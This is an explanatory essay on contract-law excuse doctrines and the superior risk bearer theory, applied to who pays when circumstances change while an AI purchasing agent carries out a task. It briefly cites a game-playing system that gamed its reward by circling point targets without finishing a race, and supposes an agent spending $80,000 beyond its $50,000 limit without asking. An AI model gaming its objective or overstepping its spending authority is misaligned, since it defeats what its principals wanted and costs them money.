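# Who bears the loss when circumstances change: the superior risk bearer theory and AI agents

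## Excused promises and instructions to AI agents

The superior risk bearer theory, from the economic analysis of contract law, holds that when an unforeseen event disrupts a contract, the loss should fall on whichever party could have prevented it or insured against it at lower cost. Judges and scholars developed the theory for bargains between people and firms, such as those over coal, crops and rented rooms. A similar problem arises when someone gives a task to an AI agent, an AI system that plans and takes actions to carry out an instruction, and circumstances change before the agent finishes. Deciding who should bear the resulting loss requires a few terms from contract law and some care about how far an instruction to a machine resembles a contract.

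### Why contracts have gaps

A contract is a promise, or more often an exchange of promises, that a court will enforce. The promisor owes a performance, and the promisee has a right to it. In a sale each side is both, since the seller owes goods and the buyer owes the price. A promisor who fails to perform normally owes expectation damages, enough money to put the promisee in the position that performance would have. These damages are easy to calculate for goods with a market price. Schwartz and Scott point out in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* that a court then needs to know only the difference between the market price and the contract price. If a farmer has promised 100 pounds of peas for $200 and delivers none, and the same peas now cost $260 elsewhere, the farmer owes the buyer $60.

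The pea contract, without the price rise, comes from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They observe that it looks complete, but that the parties probably did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Economists call such a contract incomplete and give several reasons why nearly all contracts are. People cannot foresee everything, and working out and drafting a term for every remote event they can foresee costs more than it is worth. A court could not verify some events at reasonable expense. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, or because they trust a judge to fill it later with better information.

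Using software to draft contracts has not so far eliminated gaps in them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that when AI agents built on language models negotiated contracts with each other, they left out contingencies that they could have written in ordinary words.

Courts fill many of the gaps in contracts with default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Schwartz and Scott describe a small set of these that the common law built up over centuries, including the market-price measure of damages. The rules on excuse are also defaults. Excuse, or discharge, releases a promisor from a contractual duty because of an unforeseen event, and the promisor owes no damages. Parties who want a wider or narrower release can write their own, usually in a force majeure clause.

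### Excuse decides who pays

Parties wrote clauses excusing performance before courts began to supply excuses by default. Judge Richard Posner described this history in the Seventh Circuit's *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.* (1986), a US federal appeals decision about a long-term coal contract. In the early common law, which he illustrated with *Paradine v. Jane* (1647), an unconditional promise bound the promisor despite invasion, natural disaster or a change in the law, so anyone who wanted an excuse had to write it into the contract. Later judges accepted that negotiating parties cannot anticipate every contingency, and began to supply the terms that the parties would have agreed on with enough time and foresight. Scholars call this imagined agreement a hypothetical bargain.

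The leading early example is the English case *Taylor v Caldwell*, which the Queen's Bench decided in 1863. Caldwell had agreed to let Taylor use the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall for concerts and fêtes on four days in the summer of 1861, at £100 a day. Before the first concert, a fire that was nobody's fault destroyed the hall. Taylor had already spent money on advertising and preparations, and sued. Mr Justice Blackburn described the question as whether "the loss which the plaintiffs have sustained is to fall upon the defendants". He accepted the general rule that a person who makes a positive promise must perform it or pay damages, even if an accident has made performance impossible. But both sides had bargained assuming the hall would still exist, and people making such contracts would generally say, if asked, that the deal depended on it. So he read that condition into the agreement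 and excused both sides, Taylor from paying the rent and Caldwell from providing the hall.

Excusing Caldwell did not eliminate the loss from the fire. Taylor still bore his wasted advertising expenses, and Caldwell lost the hall and the £400 hire fee. Had the court refused the excuse, Caldwell would have had to cover Taylor's loss as well. Whatever language the judge uses, a ruling on whether to release a promisor always determines who bears the loss.

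Forty years later, in *Krell v. Henry* (1903), the Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to a case in which the property was still usable. In June 1902, Henry had agreed to take Krell's rooms in Pall Mall for two days for £75, and paid £25 down. The two letters forming the contract did not mention the coronation of Edward VII, but Krell had advertised windows for watching the procession, and his housekeeper had offered the rooms for that purpose. The King fell ill, the procession did not take place on the appointed days, and Henry refused to pay the remaining £50. The court excused him because both parties had treated the procession as the foundation of the contract.

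Lord Justice Vaughan Williams tried to limit the idea. He thought that a man who hires a cab to Epsom on Derby Day at a high price still owes the fare if the race is cancelled, since any other cab would have done as well and the race was the passenger's own concern. Henry had dropped his claim to get the deposit back, so Krell kept £25 and lost the £50 balance. That split depended more on when the money was paid than on any view of who should bear the risk.

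American lawyers recognise two defences in these cases. Impracticability excuses a promisor when an unforeseen event has made performance impossible or far more burdensome, as the fire did for Caldwell. Frustration of purpose excuses a party who can still perform, nearly always by paying, when an event has made what they would be paying for worthless to them, as happened to Henry. The Seventh Circuit said frustration exists as a separate defence because paying is rarely impossible, and it treated the essential elements of the two defences as the same.

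For sales of goods the main American text is section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that states enact as their own law. Under New York's version, *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, a seller who delivers late or not at all does not breach if an event has made performance impracticable and the contract rested on the assumption that no such event would happen. The official comments, which accompany the D.C. Code's *§ 28:2-615*, draw the line more finely:

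- Increased cost alone excuses nobody, and neither does a rise in the market, because that is the very risk a fixed price covers.
- A severe shortage can excuse the seller if it comes from something like war, embargo, local crop failure or the unforeseen shutdown of a major source of supply, and if it either cuts the seller off from supplies or raises their cost markedly.
- Where the contract depended on a particular source, the seller must have taken all due measures to make sure that the source would not fail, and must hand over to the buyer any claims against the failed supplier.
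- An excused seller still has to deliver whatever the event leaves possible.

The comments also call for adjusting the contract in disputes where neither a flat "excuse" nor a flat "no excuse" is just. The loss can therefore be divided between the parties, although in the decided cases one side often bears all of it.

### The objective of an AI system as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, wanted AI researchers to borrow from this body of thought. They started with reinforcement learning, in which designers write a reward function that gives a value to every combination of situation and action, and the system learns behaviour that scores well. The function may match what people want in the circumstances its designers considered but go wrong in others. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game,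 and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race.

Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. Designers cannot think of everything, and engineering a fuller reward takes effort. Rewards leave out what nobody yet knows how to make a machine learn, just as contracts leave out what a court cannot verify. Designers also plan to revise the reward later, as contracting parties plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that a faulty objective is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that researchers should design for it much as economists study the best incomplete contract.

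In the boat race, the gap was there from the start. The paper's other main example is closer to the cases on excuse, because the circumstances change. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, but in use, a vase turns up in its path. A robot with a reward for boxes and no penalty for breakage will ignore the vase. A person hired on a contract that pays per box and has no term about vases would walk around it. She knows that her employer could charge her for the breakage, dismiss her or tell others, and she would also feel bad about breaking it. Lawyers would say that her contract contains an implied term. A fixed rule against disturbing anything would be a poor substitute for her judgment, because the boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and then nobody would mind about the vase. On this account, she can predict what the people around her would condemn,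 and the paper proposes building machines that can do the same.

Current agents usually receive their tasks in ordinary language, and the argument applies fairly easily to that case, since an instruction covers little beyond what its writer had in mind. Recent papers also continue to draw on the comparison. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) suggests that when AI agents make deals, the instructions behind them may become the evidence of what the parties intended. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts as the main instrument for governing agents, so that governance does not depend on an agent's benevolence or preferences.

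### A flood, 500 parts and $30,000

The comparison looks weaker once someone has to pay for the change in circumstances. Suppose a firm tells an AI purchasing agent to have 500 machine parts delivered by 1 March for at most $50,000. The firm is the principal, which gives the agent its task, and the company that develops or sells the agent is the provider. Before the agent places the order, a flood closes the usual factory. The only remaining seller asks $80,000, or $160 per part. The firm allowed at most $100 per part, so it is $30,000 short.

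The flood is an outside change that neither the firm nor the provider caused, and the agent made no mistake, so questions about carelessness or a defective product don't apply. Those questions would be natural if the agent had ordered 5,000 parts by accident, or had let the order sit for three weeks while the price rose, because the loss would then come from an error.

Suppose first that a human trader had promised the firm the same parts by the same date for $50,000. If a court refuses to excuse him, he loses $30,000, either by buying the parts at $80,000 to deliver them or by defaulting and owing the firm expectation damages. If the court excuses him, the firm bears the same $30,000 loss, because it pays $80,000 for parts it had expected to get for $50,000. Under the comments to section 2-615, the trader can argue for excuse because an unforeseen shutdown has raised his costs markedly.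 But the parts are still on sale, so unless both sides had counted on that particular factory, the increase begins to look like the ordinary price risk he took on.

Most of this no longer holds when an AI agent takes the trader's place. The trader accepted $50,000 as a price, but for the agent it is a limit on how much of the firm's money it may spend, and the agent has promised nothing on its own account. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield saw part of the problem. They noted that nobody bargains with a machine over its reward function and that designer and machine share "in principle, the same goal", so the machine has no separate interest for a contract to protect or threaten. They thought that a conflict of interest could return wherever the stated objective and the true one diverge. They judged outside penalties, such as damages or lost business, "difficult to transpose to the AI context".

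Legal scholarship also gives reasons to doubt that an AI agent can bear a loss itself. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the law can discipline human agents with financial and even criminal penalties, but cannot do the same to software agents. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), an AI system that causes a financial loss or a breach of contract cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person, and its owner may also escape liability by arguing that the decision was unforeseeable. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also notes that AI agents lack legal personhood and that it is difficult to hold the humans behind them liable. These works discuss losses caused by the agent's own conduct, but the agent is no easier to sue when an outside event, such as a flood, causes the loss.

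The agent also has no price it can raise to cover the risk. A trader who expects to bear the risk of floods can quote $55,000 instead of $50,000, and over many orders the extra $5,000 covers the occasional loss. The agent owns nothing and keeps no fee. The firm pays the provider for the service, and the provider may well have set its charge without knowing about this order.

### Three meanings of "the agent bears the loss"

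If the agent itself cannot pay, the phrase must mean something else. The simplest reading is that the provider pays. Like the trader, a provider is a legal person with assets and a price list, but it has normally sold the use of a purchasing system and has not promised anyone 500 parts. It would owe the $30,000 only if its contract with the firm, or some rule of law, put that risk on it.

It can also mean that a fund set aside for the agent pays. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for markets in which people and AI agents hand tasks to one another, would require whoever takes on a task to place a financial stake in escrow before starting. If the party who delegated the task disputes the result and software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the agent or person who posted the stake gets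 it back. The paper also suggests that an agent that defaults might have to cover the difference in price when the task is auctioned again. This would build the market-price measure of damages into software, and in the firm's case it would come to $30,000. But the proposal does not treat every outside change as a default. It lists a jump in the cost of outside resources among the reasons to reassign a task, and it asks for clauses that allow renegotiation after unforeseen external events.

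It matters a good deal who put the money into any such fund, because a provider that did so is paying indirectly and a firm that did so is compensating itself.

The remaining possibility is that the failure counts against the agent in training or evaluation. Tomašev and colleagues would lower the reputation score of an agent that fails, and an agent with a low score would face caps on the value of its transactions and closer oversight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would have designers build in an internal penalty for actions that the agent predicts people would judge wrongful, as a rough counterpart to guilt. Neither approach compensates the firm, which is still $30,000 short. The penalty can only improve how agents behave on later tasks, and whether it does depends on what is penalized. If the agent's score falls because no parts arrived on 1 March, it is being penalized for a flood. Lowering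 the score because the agent spent $80,000 without asking would instead penalize its own choice. Whether it was entitled to make that choice is a separate question from who pays for the parts.

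## The superior risk bearer theory: loss goes to the cheaper preventer or insurer

For contracts between people or firms, the best-known economic answer to who should pay comes from Posner and Rosenfield's *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (1977). It argues that rational parties would have placed the loss on whichever of them could prevent it or insure against it more cheaply, so courts should do the same when the contract doesn't assign the loss. Nine years later Posner, by then a judge, included a short version of this argument in his opinion in the Carbon County coal case. *A New Theory of Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration*, a later article, still describes it as the standard and highly influential economic account of excuse.

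The superior risk bearer theory offered judges a standard for applying section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code. The section depends on two terms, "basic assumption" and "impracticable", but Walt points out in *Expectations, Loss Distribution and Commercial Impracticability* that the statute defines neither and the official comments supply no standard. Prance (1986) reviewed the decided cases in *Commercial Impracticability* and found that judges had carefully analysed "basic assumption" in almost none of them. Many judges asked instead whether the event was unforeseen or unforeseeable, although neither word appears in the statute's text.

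The 1974 Massachusetts case *Mishara Construction v. Transit-Mixed Concrete* illustrates the difficulty. Transit had agreed to supply all the concrete for a housing project at $13.25 a cubic yard. A labour dispute broke out, pickets stood at the site for two years, and Transit made almost no deliveries. Mishara bought its concrete elsewhere at a higher price and sued for the difference. In its opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Part V. Performance and Non-Performance*, the court described a contract as a trade in risks. Each side gets certainty about price, quantity and time, and in return takes the chance that the market will move or its costs will rise. The jury had to decide whether the parties had tacitly assigned the risk of a picket line to the supplier. The court told jurors to look at the facts the parties knew, such as the history of labour trouble. But two companies may know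 all about past strikes and still have no view on who should pay for the next one. Under Posner and Rosenfield's approach, the jury would also ask which company could have carried the risk at lower cost.

They applied the same approach to every kind of excuse. Wagner's *In Defense of the Impossibility Defense* (1995) quotes them as finding "no functional distinction" separating impracticability from impossibility and frustration.

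### Why rational parties would move the risk

Suppose a grower agrees in spring to deliver a crop to a grain elevator, a business that buys, stores and resells grain. The crop has a 2% chance of failing, and for now we assume that neither side can reduce that chance. If the crop fails, replacement grain will cost $100,000 more than the contract price. The grower bears that loss if a court enforces the promise, and the elevator bears it if the court excuses the grower. The average loss is 2% of $100,000, or $2,000, whoever bears the risk.

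The grower is more risk-averse than the elevator, however, because a $100,000 loss could mean losing the farm. The grower would pay up to $2,900 to be free of the risk for the season. That is $900 more than the average loss of $2,000, and the $900 is the grower's cost of bearing the risk. The elevator has larger reserves and many suppliers, so it would pay only $2,100, and its cost of bearing the same risk is $100.

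Suppose the first draft of the contract puts the risk on the grower. If the elevator takes over the risk and the price of the crop drops by $2,500, the grower gives up $2,500 to avoid a burden of $2,900, and the elevator saves $2,500 in return for a burden of $2,100. Each is $400 better off. Moving the risk creates the $800 gain, and any price cut between $2,100 and $2,900 divides it between them. Shawn Bayern, reviewing later work for the online law journal Jotwell in 2019, reports that Posner and Rosenfield thought rational parties assign risks to the better bearer because, under any other assignment, both could gain by moving the risk and adjusting the price.

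Most contracts have no clause about crop failure, because the parties don't think of it or don't want to pay a lawyer to write one. Posner and Rosenfield would have the court supply the term that the parties would have agreed on. Economists and lawyers call this a majoritarian default rule, which Wagner explains as a term that most parties would have wanted because it maximises their joint gains. Parties with ordinary needs can then rely on the default, and only those with unusual needs have to write their own term.

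On this view, excuse works like insurance. The elevator insures the grower against crop failure, and the grower pays the premium by accepting a lower price for the crop. According to Wagner, many commentators defended excuse as efficient insurance against risks that nobody could control. But if courts excused growers even where the elevator was the worse risk bearer, growers could lose more through lower prices than the protection was worth to them.

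This reasoning does little for the two parties in court. They fixed their price without thinking about crop failure, so it probably includes no premium for that risk, and the ruling only moves $100,000 from one to the other. The economic benefit comes mainly from later contracts, whose parties can learn the rule and set their prices to match. The argument also depends on a factual claim about what businesses want. Bayern stresses that the argument is a prediction as well as a recommendation, and Uri Benoliel later tested the prediction against commercial contracts and found evidence against it.

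### Adding the cost of prevention

So far neither side could reduce the chance of a crop failure. To allow for precautions, add up three amounts for each party:

total cost = cost of precautions + (remaining chance of loss × size of loss) + cost of bearing the remaining risk

In symbols this is *C* = *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* + *R*, where *x* is what the party spends on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of a loss given that spending, *L* is the size of the loss and *R* is the cost of bearing the remaining risk. The superior risk bearer is the party with the smaller *C*.

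Now suppose that for $400 the grower can treat the seed and cut the chance of failure from 2% to 0.5%. The elevator has no precaution of its own. The invented figures become:

| Who bears the loss | Precautions | Expected loss | Cost of bearing risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grower, with no useful precaution available | $0 | $2,000 | $900 | $2,900 |
| Grower, treating the seed | $400 | $500 | $900 | $1,800 |
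| Elevator | $0 | $2,000 | $100 | $2,100 |

Without a useful precaution, excusing the grower saves $800. With seed treatment available, holding the grower to the promise saves $300, and the grower should bear the loss. The elevator is still much the cheaper insurer, but the grower is the cheaper preventer, and in this case prevention is worth more. (The table leaves the grower's cost of bearing risk at $900. It would probably fall along with the chance of a loss, which would only strengthen the result.)

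A common way to apply the theory is to ask first whether either party could have prevented the event for less than the loss it was likely to cause and, if not, which of them could insure against it more cheaply. This shortcut is handy, but it can pick the party with the higher total cost. Suppose the seed treatment costs $1,000. It is still worth buying by itself, since it removes $1,500 of expected loss, but the grower's total is now $2,400, compared with $2,100 for the elevator. A judge who stopped at the first question would wrongly put the loss on the grower.

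The elevator's $2,100 also assumes that the grower doesn't treat the seed. A grower who knows that the elevator will absorb any loss may not bother to, a weakening of care that economists call moral hazard. If a court could check afterwards whether the grower had treated the seed, it could excuse only those growers who had. The total would then be $1,000, made up of $400 for the treatment, $500 of expected loss and $100 for the elevator's cost of bearing risk, which is cheaper than anything in the table. Excuse law already partly does this. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, excuses a party only if the event made performance impracticable "without his fault", as Prance quotes it. But a court can apply that condition reliably only if it has good evidence of what the grower did months earlier.

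### What makes one party the cheaper insurer

When nobody could have prevented an event at a sensible cost, the comparison between the parties depends on the size of the loss and the cost of bearing it. A party can be better placed to bear the loss for several reasons, and these may favor different parties.

The elevator's main advantage is diversification. Suppose it has contracts with 100 growers, each with a 2% chance per year of a crop failure that causes a $100,000 loss, and the failures are unrelated. It can expect about two failures a year. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, is about $14,000 for one contract but about $1,400 per contract when averaged over all 100. The elevator can therefore treat crop failure as a fairly regular business expense, which a single grower can't do. But if one disease wipes out every crop in the region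 in the same year, having 100 growers is no better than having one. A party that looks like a natural insurer in ordinary years may be a poor one against correlated losses like these.

A party that can't spread the risk itself may be able to buy insurance. If an insurer will sell the grower full cover for $2,300, the grower's cost of bearing risk falls from $900 to $300, the amount the insurer charges above the average loss. Bayern's account of Posner and Rosenfield includes both kinds of cheap bearer, giving as examples a party able to buy insurance and the government.

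Insuring cheaply also requires information. To set aside the right reserve or buy enough cover, a party has to estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost. Often neither party has all the facts. The grower knows which fields have a history of disease, but only the elevator knows what it has promised its own customers and what a missed delivery would cost it. A court applying the theory then has to judge which party could have obtained the missing information at lower cost, and there is no formula for making that judgment.

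Finally, one party may be better able to reduce the loss once the event has happened. Posner wrote in his opinion for the Seventh Circuit that a promisor might want to make an unconditional promise because he can insure better than the promisee or can more easily find a substitute for the promised performance. If the elevator's network of suppliers let it replace the grain for an extra $60,000 instead of $100,000, its expected loss would be $1,200. Adding its $100 cost of bearing risk would bring the total to $1,300, which is less than the $1,800 total for a grower who treats the seed for $400. *An Economic Analysis of the Impossibility Doctrine* (Bruce 1982) slightly modified Posner and Rosenfield's theory to give more weight to this ability to reduce the loss.

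American sales law uses a simple version of this comparison for goods destroyed before the buyer receives them. *UCC § 2-510* describes section 2-509 of the Uniform Commercial Code as generally placing the risk on the party who controls the goods and can be expected to insure them, whether or not that party owns them. The drafters wanted to spare courts the old disputes about when ownership had passed. Control is a rough sign of who can prevent a loss, and a court can usually tell who had the goods. Excuse cases have no such sign, so judges would have to estimate most of the quantities in the formula. Sykes (1990), in *The Doctrine of Commercial Impracticability in a Second-Best World*, thought the economic benefit of excuse was too small to justify the uncertainty and litigation.

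### Blight, a burned hall and a postponed procession

Posner's example in the coal case also involves a grower and a grain elevator. The grower agrees before the season to sell his crop, blight destroys it, and the elevator sues. Courts ordinarily excuse the grower, and Posner gave two reasons why they should. The grower "has every incentive to avoid the blight", so if blight strikes anyway, he probably could not have prevented it. The elevator can better absorb the loss because it buys from many growers, and blight will not hit all of them in the same season.

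The first reason depends on the fact that an excused grower still loses the income from his own crop. He is plainly the one who could take precautions, which can be a ground for holding him liable, as in the table, but the risk to his own income may be enough to make him take them. In the invented example, treating the seed costs $400 and lowers the chance of failure by 1.5 percentage points. A grower who stands to lose more than about $26,700 of his own money in a failed season will treat the seed whatever the court does about the elevator's $100,000. Excusing him then does not reduce the care he takes, and the total cost is the $1,000 worked out earlier. The result reverses if the grower has little of his own at stake, for example because crop insurance already covers his income. So a court has to ask what the promisor would lose even if excused, as well as what precautions he could have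 taken.

The same reasoning helps with *Taylor v Caldwell*, where the court excused Caldwell after the music hall he controlled burned down. Bayern gives fire as an example of a risk that a seller can more easily avoid while the goods are still in its hands. Applied mechanically, that example would make Caldwell the superior risk bearer. The theory can accommodate the court's decision, though, because the threat of losing the building and £400 in hire fees already gave Caldwell strong reason to guard against fire. Taylor was also the one who knew how much he had spent on advertising. Similarly, Wagner reports that Posner and Rosenfield would discharge the contract of an employee who died before finishing it if the employer sought damages for the death. Threatening the estate with damages would do little to make employees more careful to stay alive.

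The theory is flexible enough that if Caldwell had lost, an economist could have called that result efficient too, by pointing to his control of the building. Without some measure of the costs on each side, it is hard to say which decision in *Taylor* would have counted against the theory.

Posner also reinterpreted *Krell v. Henry*, in which the Court of Appeal released Henry from paying the balance for rooms overlooking the postponed coronation procession. Posner asked which party the contract had implicitly assigned the risk to. He thought Henry had surely not meant to insure Krell against a postponement, since Krell could let the rooms again at the same high rent for the new date. In the formula's terms, the loss was much smaller for Krell if he could find another tenant, while Henry would have paid £75 for two days in Pall Mall without a procession to watch.

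The judges in 1903 decided the case by asking whether both sides had treated the procession as the foundation of the contract, without comparing Krell and Henry as insurers. According to the Open Casebook text, one of them, Lord Justice Romer, agreed only "with some doubt". He wondered whether the parties had failed to think of the risk that the procession would not take place, and whether Henry had taken on that risk. Krell's barrister did mention insurance, but he argued that excusing Henry would make someone in Krell's position an unpaid insurer of the other party's hopes and expectations.

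The two readings would diverge if the coronation had been cancelled permanently. Krell would have had no new date to sell, so Posner's reason for putting the loss on him would mostly have disappeared. The court's reasoning would still have excused Henry, because the procession was the foundation of the contract either way. Posner's account therefore fits the outcome of *Krell* better than it describes the rule the judges thought they were applying.

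### The Carbon County coal contract

The dispute Posner decided in 1986 was larger and less sympathetic. In 1978 the Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO), an electric utility, agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years from Carbon County Coal, a partnership that had a mine in Wyoming. The price started at $24 a ton and could go up but not down. By 1985 escalation clauses had raised it to $44. NIPSCO had guaranteed both price and quantity to get an assured supply of low-sulphur coal.

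Then other utilities began selling electricity for less than it cost NIPSCO to generate its own from this coal. When NIPSCO asked to raise its rates in 1983, the Indiana Public Service Commission agreed, but ordered it to make a good-faith effort to buy the cheaper electricity. NIPSCO could no longer expect to recover the cost of the coal from its customers. In April 1985 it stopped taking deliveries and asked a federal court to declare that it was excused. Carbon County counterclaimed for breach, and after a six-week trial the jury awarded it $181 million. The mine, which had no other customer, shut soon after the judgment.

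NIPSCO relied first on its force majeure clause, which let it stop taking coal if an order of civil authority wholly or partly prevented it from using the coal. The Seventh Circuit held that the Commission's orders did not prevent NIPSCO from using the coal, but only from making its customers pay for a bad forecast. Posner contrasted this with an order to close a plant because of a safety or pollution hazard, which he said would have been a true case of force majeure. NIPSCO would not have caused either kind of order, but only a closure order would have stopped it from using the coal.

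NIPSCO's other defences were frustration and impracticability, and Posner set out the superior risk bearer test in addressing them. He described both doctrines, along with force majeure, as ways of shifting risk to the party better able to bear it, either because that party can better prevent the event or because it can better reduce the harm, for example by insuring. He then held that the test did not apply. Courts use these doctrines to carry out what the parties presumably intended, so the doctrines "have no place when the contract explicitly assigns a particular risk". A fixed price assigns the seller the risk that the market will rise and the buyer the risk that it will fall. NIPSCO had accepted the buyer's risk more clearly than most because it had agreed to a minimum price. A government body's part in making the bargain a bad one did not change the result, since government action is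 among the ordinary causes of price changes.

So the famous statement of the test did not decide the case. Posner never compared the two companies as risk bearers. If he had, NIPSCO would probably have lost anyway. Neither side could have prevented the fall in fuel prices, and NIPSCO had more than $4 billion in assets and almost $2 billion a year in revenue, while the mine depended on a single buyer. But *Carbon County* is better evidence that courts accept the limit on the theory than that they compare the parties as risk bearers.

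Carbon County also asked the court to order NIPSCO to keep taking the coal, and Posner refused. He imagined coal that cost $20 a ton to mine, had a contract price of $40, and was available elsewhere for $10. Carbon County would gain $20 on each ton and NIPSCO would lose $30, so both would be better off if NIPSCO paid, for example, $25 a ton to cancel the deal. Continuing to mine would waste $10 a ton. Posner thought NIPSCO had been right, economically, to stop buying. He said it owed damages because the contract had given it the risk of market changes, not because it should have kept buying coal it did not need. NIPSCO could therefore pay for the change in circumstances and still stop performing.

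### How far an express term reaches

The theory itself implies that express terms take priority. Courts supply a hypothetical bargain because the parties did not make a real one, so a judge who replaced a real bargain with an imagined one would defeat the purpose. The main legal texts also allow for this priority. Section 2-615 applies "except so far as a seller may have assumed a greater obligation", and the *Restatement* grants excuse "unless the language or the circumstances indicate the contrary", in the wording Prance sets out. A party can therefore knowingly accept a risk that the other side could have borne more cheaply, perhaps because it was paid well to do so.

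However, a number in a document does not always assign a risk. The fixed price in *Carbon County* assigned one because the two companies had taken opposite sides of a bet on fuel prices. Nobody made such a bet with the firm when it set a $50,000 limit on its AI purchasing agent, so the limit does not settle who bears the loss if the parts cost more.

Even a real fixed price does not put every risk of higher costs on the seller. Posner's grower had presumably agreed a price for his crop too, and blight would make it more expensive for him to find replacement grain, yet Posner used him as the standard example of a promisor whom courts excuse. The price must therefore cover ordinary market movements but not the destruction of the crop that the parties had in mind. A court has to interpret the contract to decide which risks the price covers before it can compare the parties' costs.

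A year after *Carbon County*, another federal appeals court was much more lenient toward a party that had made an express promise. Westinghouse had sold a nuclear reactor to a Florida utility and promised to remove the used fuel and dispose of it however it chose. Both sides expected Westinghouse to reprocess the fuel and make about $20 million. A change in federal policy then ruled out reprocessing, and storing the fuel instead was going to cost Westinghouse $80 million. The Fourth Circuit excused Westinghouse in *Florida Power & Light v. Westinghouse* (1987). According to Wagner, the court relied on the fact that the change had replaced the expected profit with a loss four or five times as large. The court considered how badly the event had hurt Westinghouse, whereas Posner and Rosenfield would have asked whether Westinghouse or the utility could have borne the loss at lower cost.

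## The case for enforcing the promise as written

Several economists agree that contracts should put risks on whoever can bear them most cheaply, but doubt that letting judges excuse promisors helps. They would generally hold a promisor to the promise unless the contract itself excuses the promisor. Sykes explained the reasons in a 1990 article, using a small model of a producer and a buyer.

### Sykes's producer and buyer

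A producer agrees to make an item for a buyer at a fixed price *r*. The item is worth *V* to the buyer and will cost *c* to make, but nobody knows *c* when the two sides sign. Under an excuse rule with threshold *B*, the court discharges the producer if *c* exceeds *B*. The producer then delivers nothing and owes nothing, and the buyer keeps the price.

If the law allows no excuse for nonperformance, a producer who performs makes *r* − *c*, and one who defaults owes expectation damages of *V* − *r*. The producer therefore performs whenever *c* is less than *V* and pays damages otherwise. The buyer gets *V* − *r* either way, in goods or in money, so damages insure the buyer completely and the producer bears all the risk.

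With an excuse, the buyer gets *V* − *r* only when the cost stays at or below *B*. If *B* is lower than *V*, the producer can also refuse to make an item worth more than it costs. Suppose *V* is $100, *B* is $85 and the cost is $90. The producer can refuse, and the two sides have to renegotiate to save the $10 gain. Setting *B* at *V* or higher avoids this problem, because the excuse then applies only when the item costs more to make than it is worth. Such an excuse only moves risk from the producer to the buyer, so the argument for it has to depend on how much each of them minds risk.

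A risk-neutral producer bears risk at no cost, so moving the risk to the buyer saves nothing, and it adds a cost if the buyer is at all risk-averse. On risk-sharing grounds, then, a court should never excuse a risk-neutral producer. Many promisors are probably risk-neutral, since a large company whose shareholders also own pieces of many other companies has little reason to pay to avoid the risk of one bad contract.

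An excuse can leave a risk-averse producer worse off, because the buyer gives up damages in the bad cases and will pay less for the item in return. The lower price hurts the producer when costs are high but not high enough for the excuse to apply. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be $60, $98 or $120, with *V* still at $100. At a price of $90 and with no excuse, the producer gains $30, loses $8 or pays damages of $10, and the buyer makes $10 every time. If the court excuses the producer when the cost is $120, a risk-neutral buyer needs to make $15 in each of the other two cases to do as well on average, so the price falls to $85. The producer then gains $25, loses $13 or breaks even. Its average gain is $4 under either rule, but its worst loss rises from $10 to $13. A producer that would go bankrupt after losing $12 is worse off with the excuse, and a risk-averse buyer would push the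 price lower still.

Sykes also gave a case that favours excuse. *V* is $100, *r* is $80, and the cost is either $60 or $120. At $60 the deal creates a gain of $40, which the price splits equally. At $120 the producer shouldn't make the item, and if the contract is discharged, neither side gains or loses. Suppose the two costs are equally likely and the price would be $90 without an excuse, so that each side makes $10 on average with or without it.

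| Rule and price | Cost is $60 | Cost is $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge, $80 | Producer +$20, buyer +$20 | Producer $0, buyer $0 |
| Damages, $90 | Producer +$30, buyer +$10 | Producer −$10, buyer +$10 |

Two equally risk-averse parties do best by sharing good and bad outcomes equally, as discharge does here. One measure of the improvement is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Under damages, the producer ends up $20 above or below its average, a variance of 400, and the buyer bears no risk. Under discharge, each side ends up $10 above or below its average, a variance of 100 each and 200 in total. If the cost of bearing risk is proportional to variance, discharge halves the total cost.

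This depends on $80 being exactly halfway between the producer's low cost and the buyer's value. At a price of $65, discharge gives the producer $5 or nothing and the buyer $35 or nothing. The total variance rises to about 313, which removes more than half of discharge's advantage over damages, and the buyer bears nearly all the risk. The parties must also mind risk equally. If the buyer minds it three times as much as the producer does, discharge does no better than damages at $80 and much worse at $65. Nothing in ordinary bargaining makes the price settle halfway. A producer with many rivals, for example, will accept a price close to its cost. A judge also usually can't tell how much either company minds risk.

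### What the buyer spends and how hard it looks for a substitute

Excuse also affects what the buyer does while it waits. Suppose the buyer can spend $10 refitting its plant, which makes the item worth $15 more if it arrives, and there is an even chance that the item will be worth making. The refit returns $7.50 on average, less than it costs. But a buyer entitled to full damages will pay for it anyway, since it collects the extra $15 from the producer even if the item never comes. In *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (2003), Schwartz and Scott credit Steven Shavell with identifying this overinvestment problem in 1980. Excusing the producer would solve the problem here, because the buyer would get nothing if the item weren't made and so wouldn't pay for the refit.

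The cure matters much less for the unlikely events that excuse usually concerns. If the chance of failure is 2% instead of 50%, a $10 refit is worth making if it adds more than about $10.20 in value. A fully insured buyer makes it if it adds more than $10, so the two rules lead to different decisions only when the refit adds between $10 and about $10.20.

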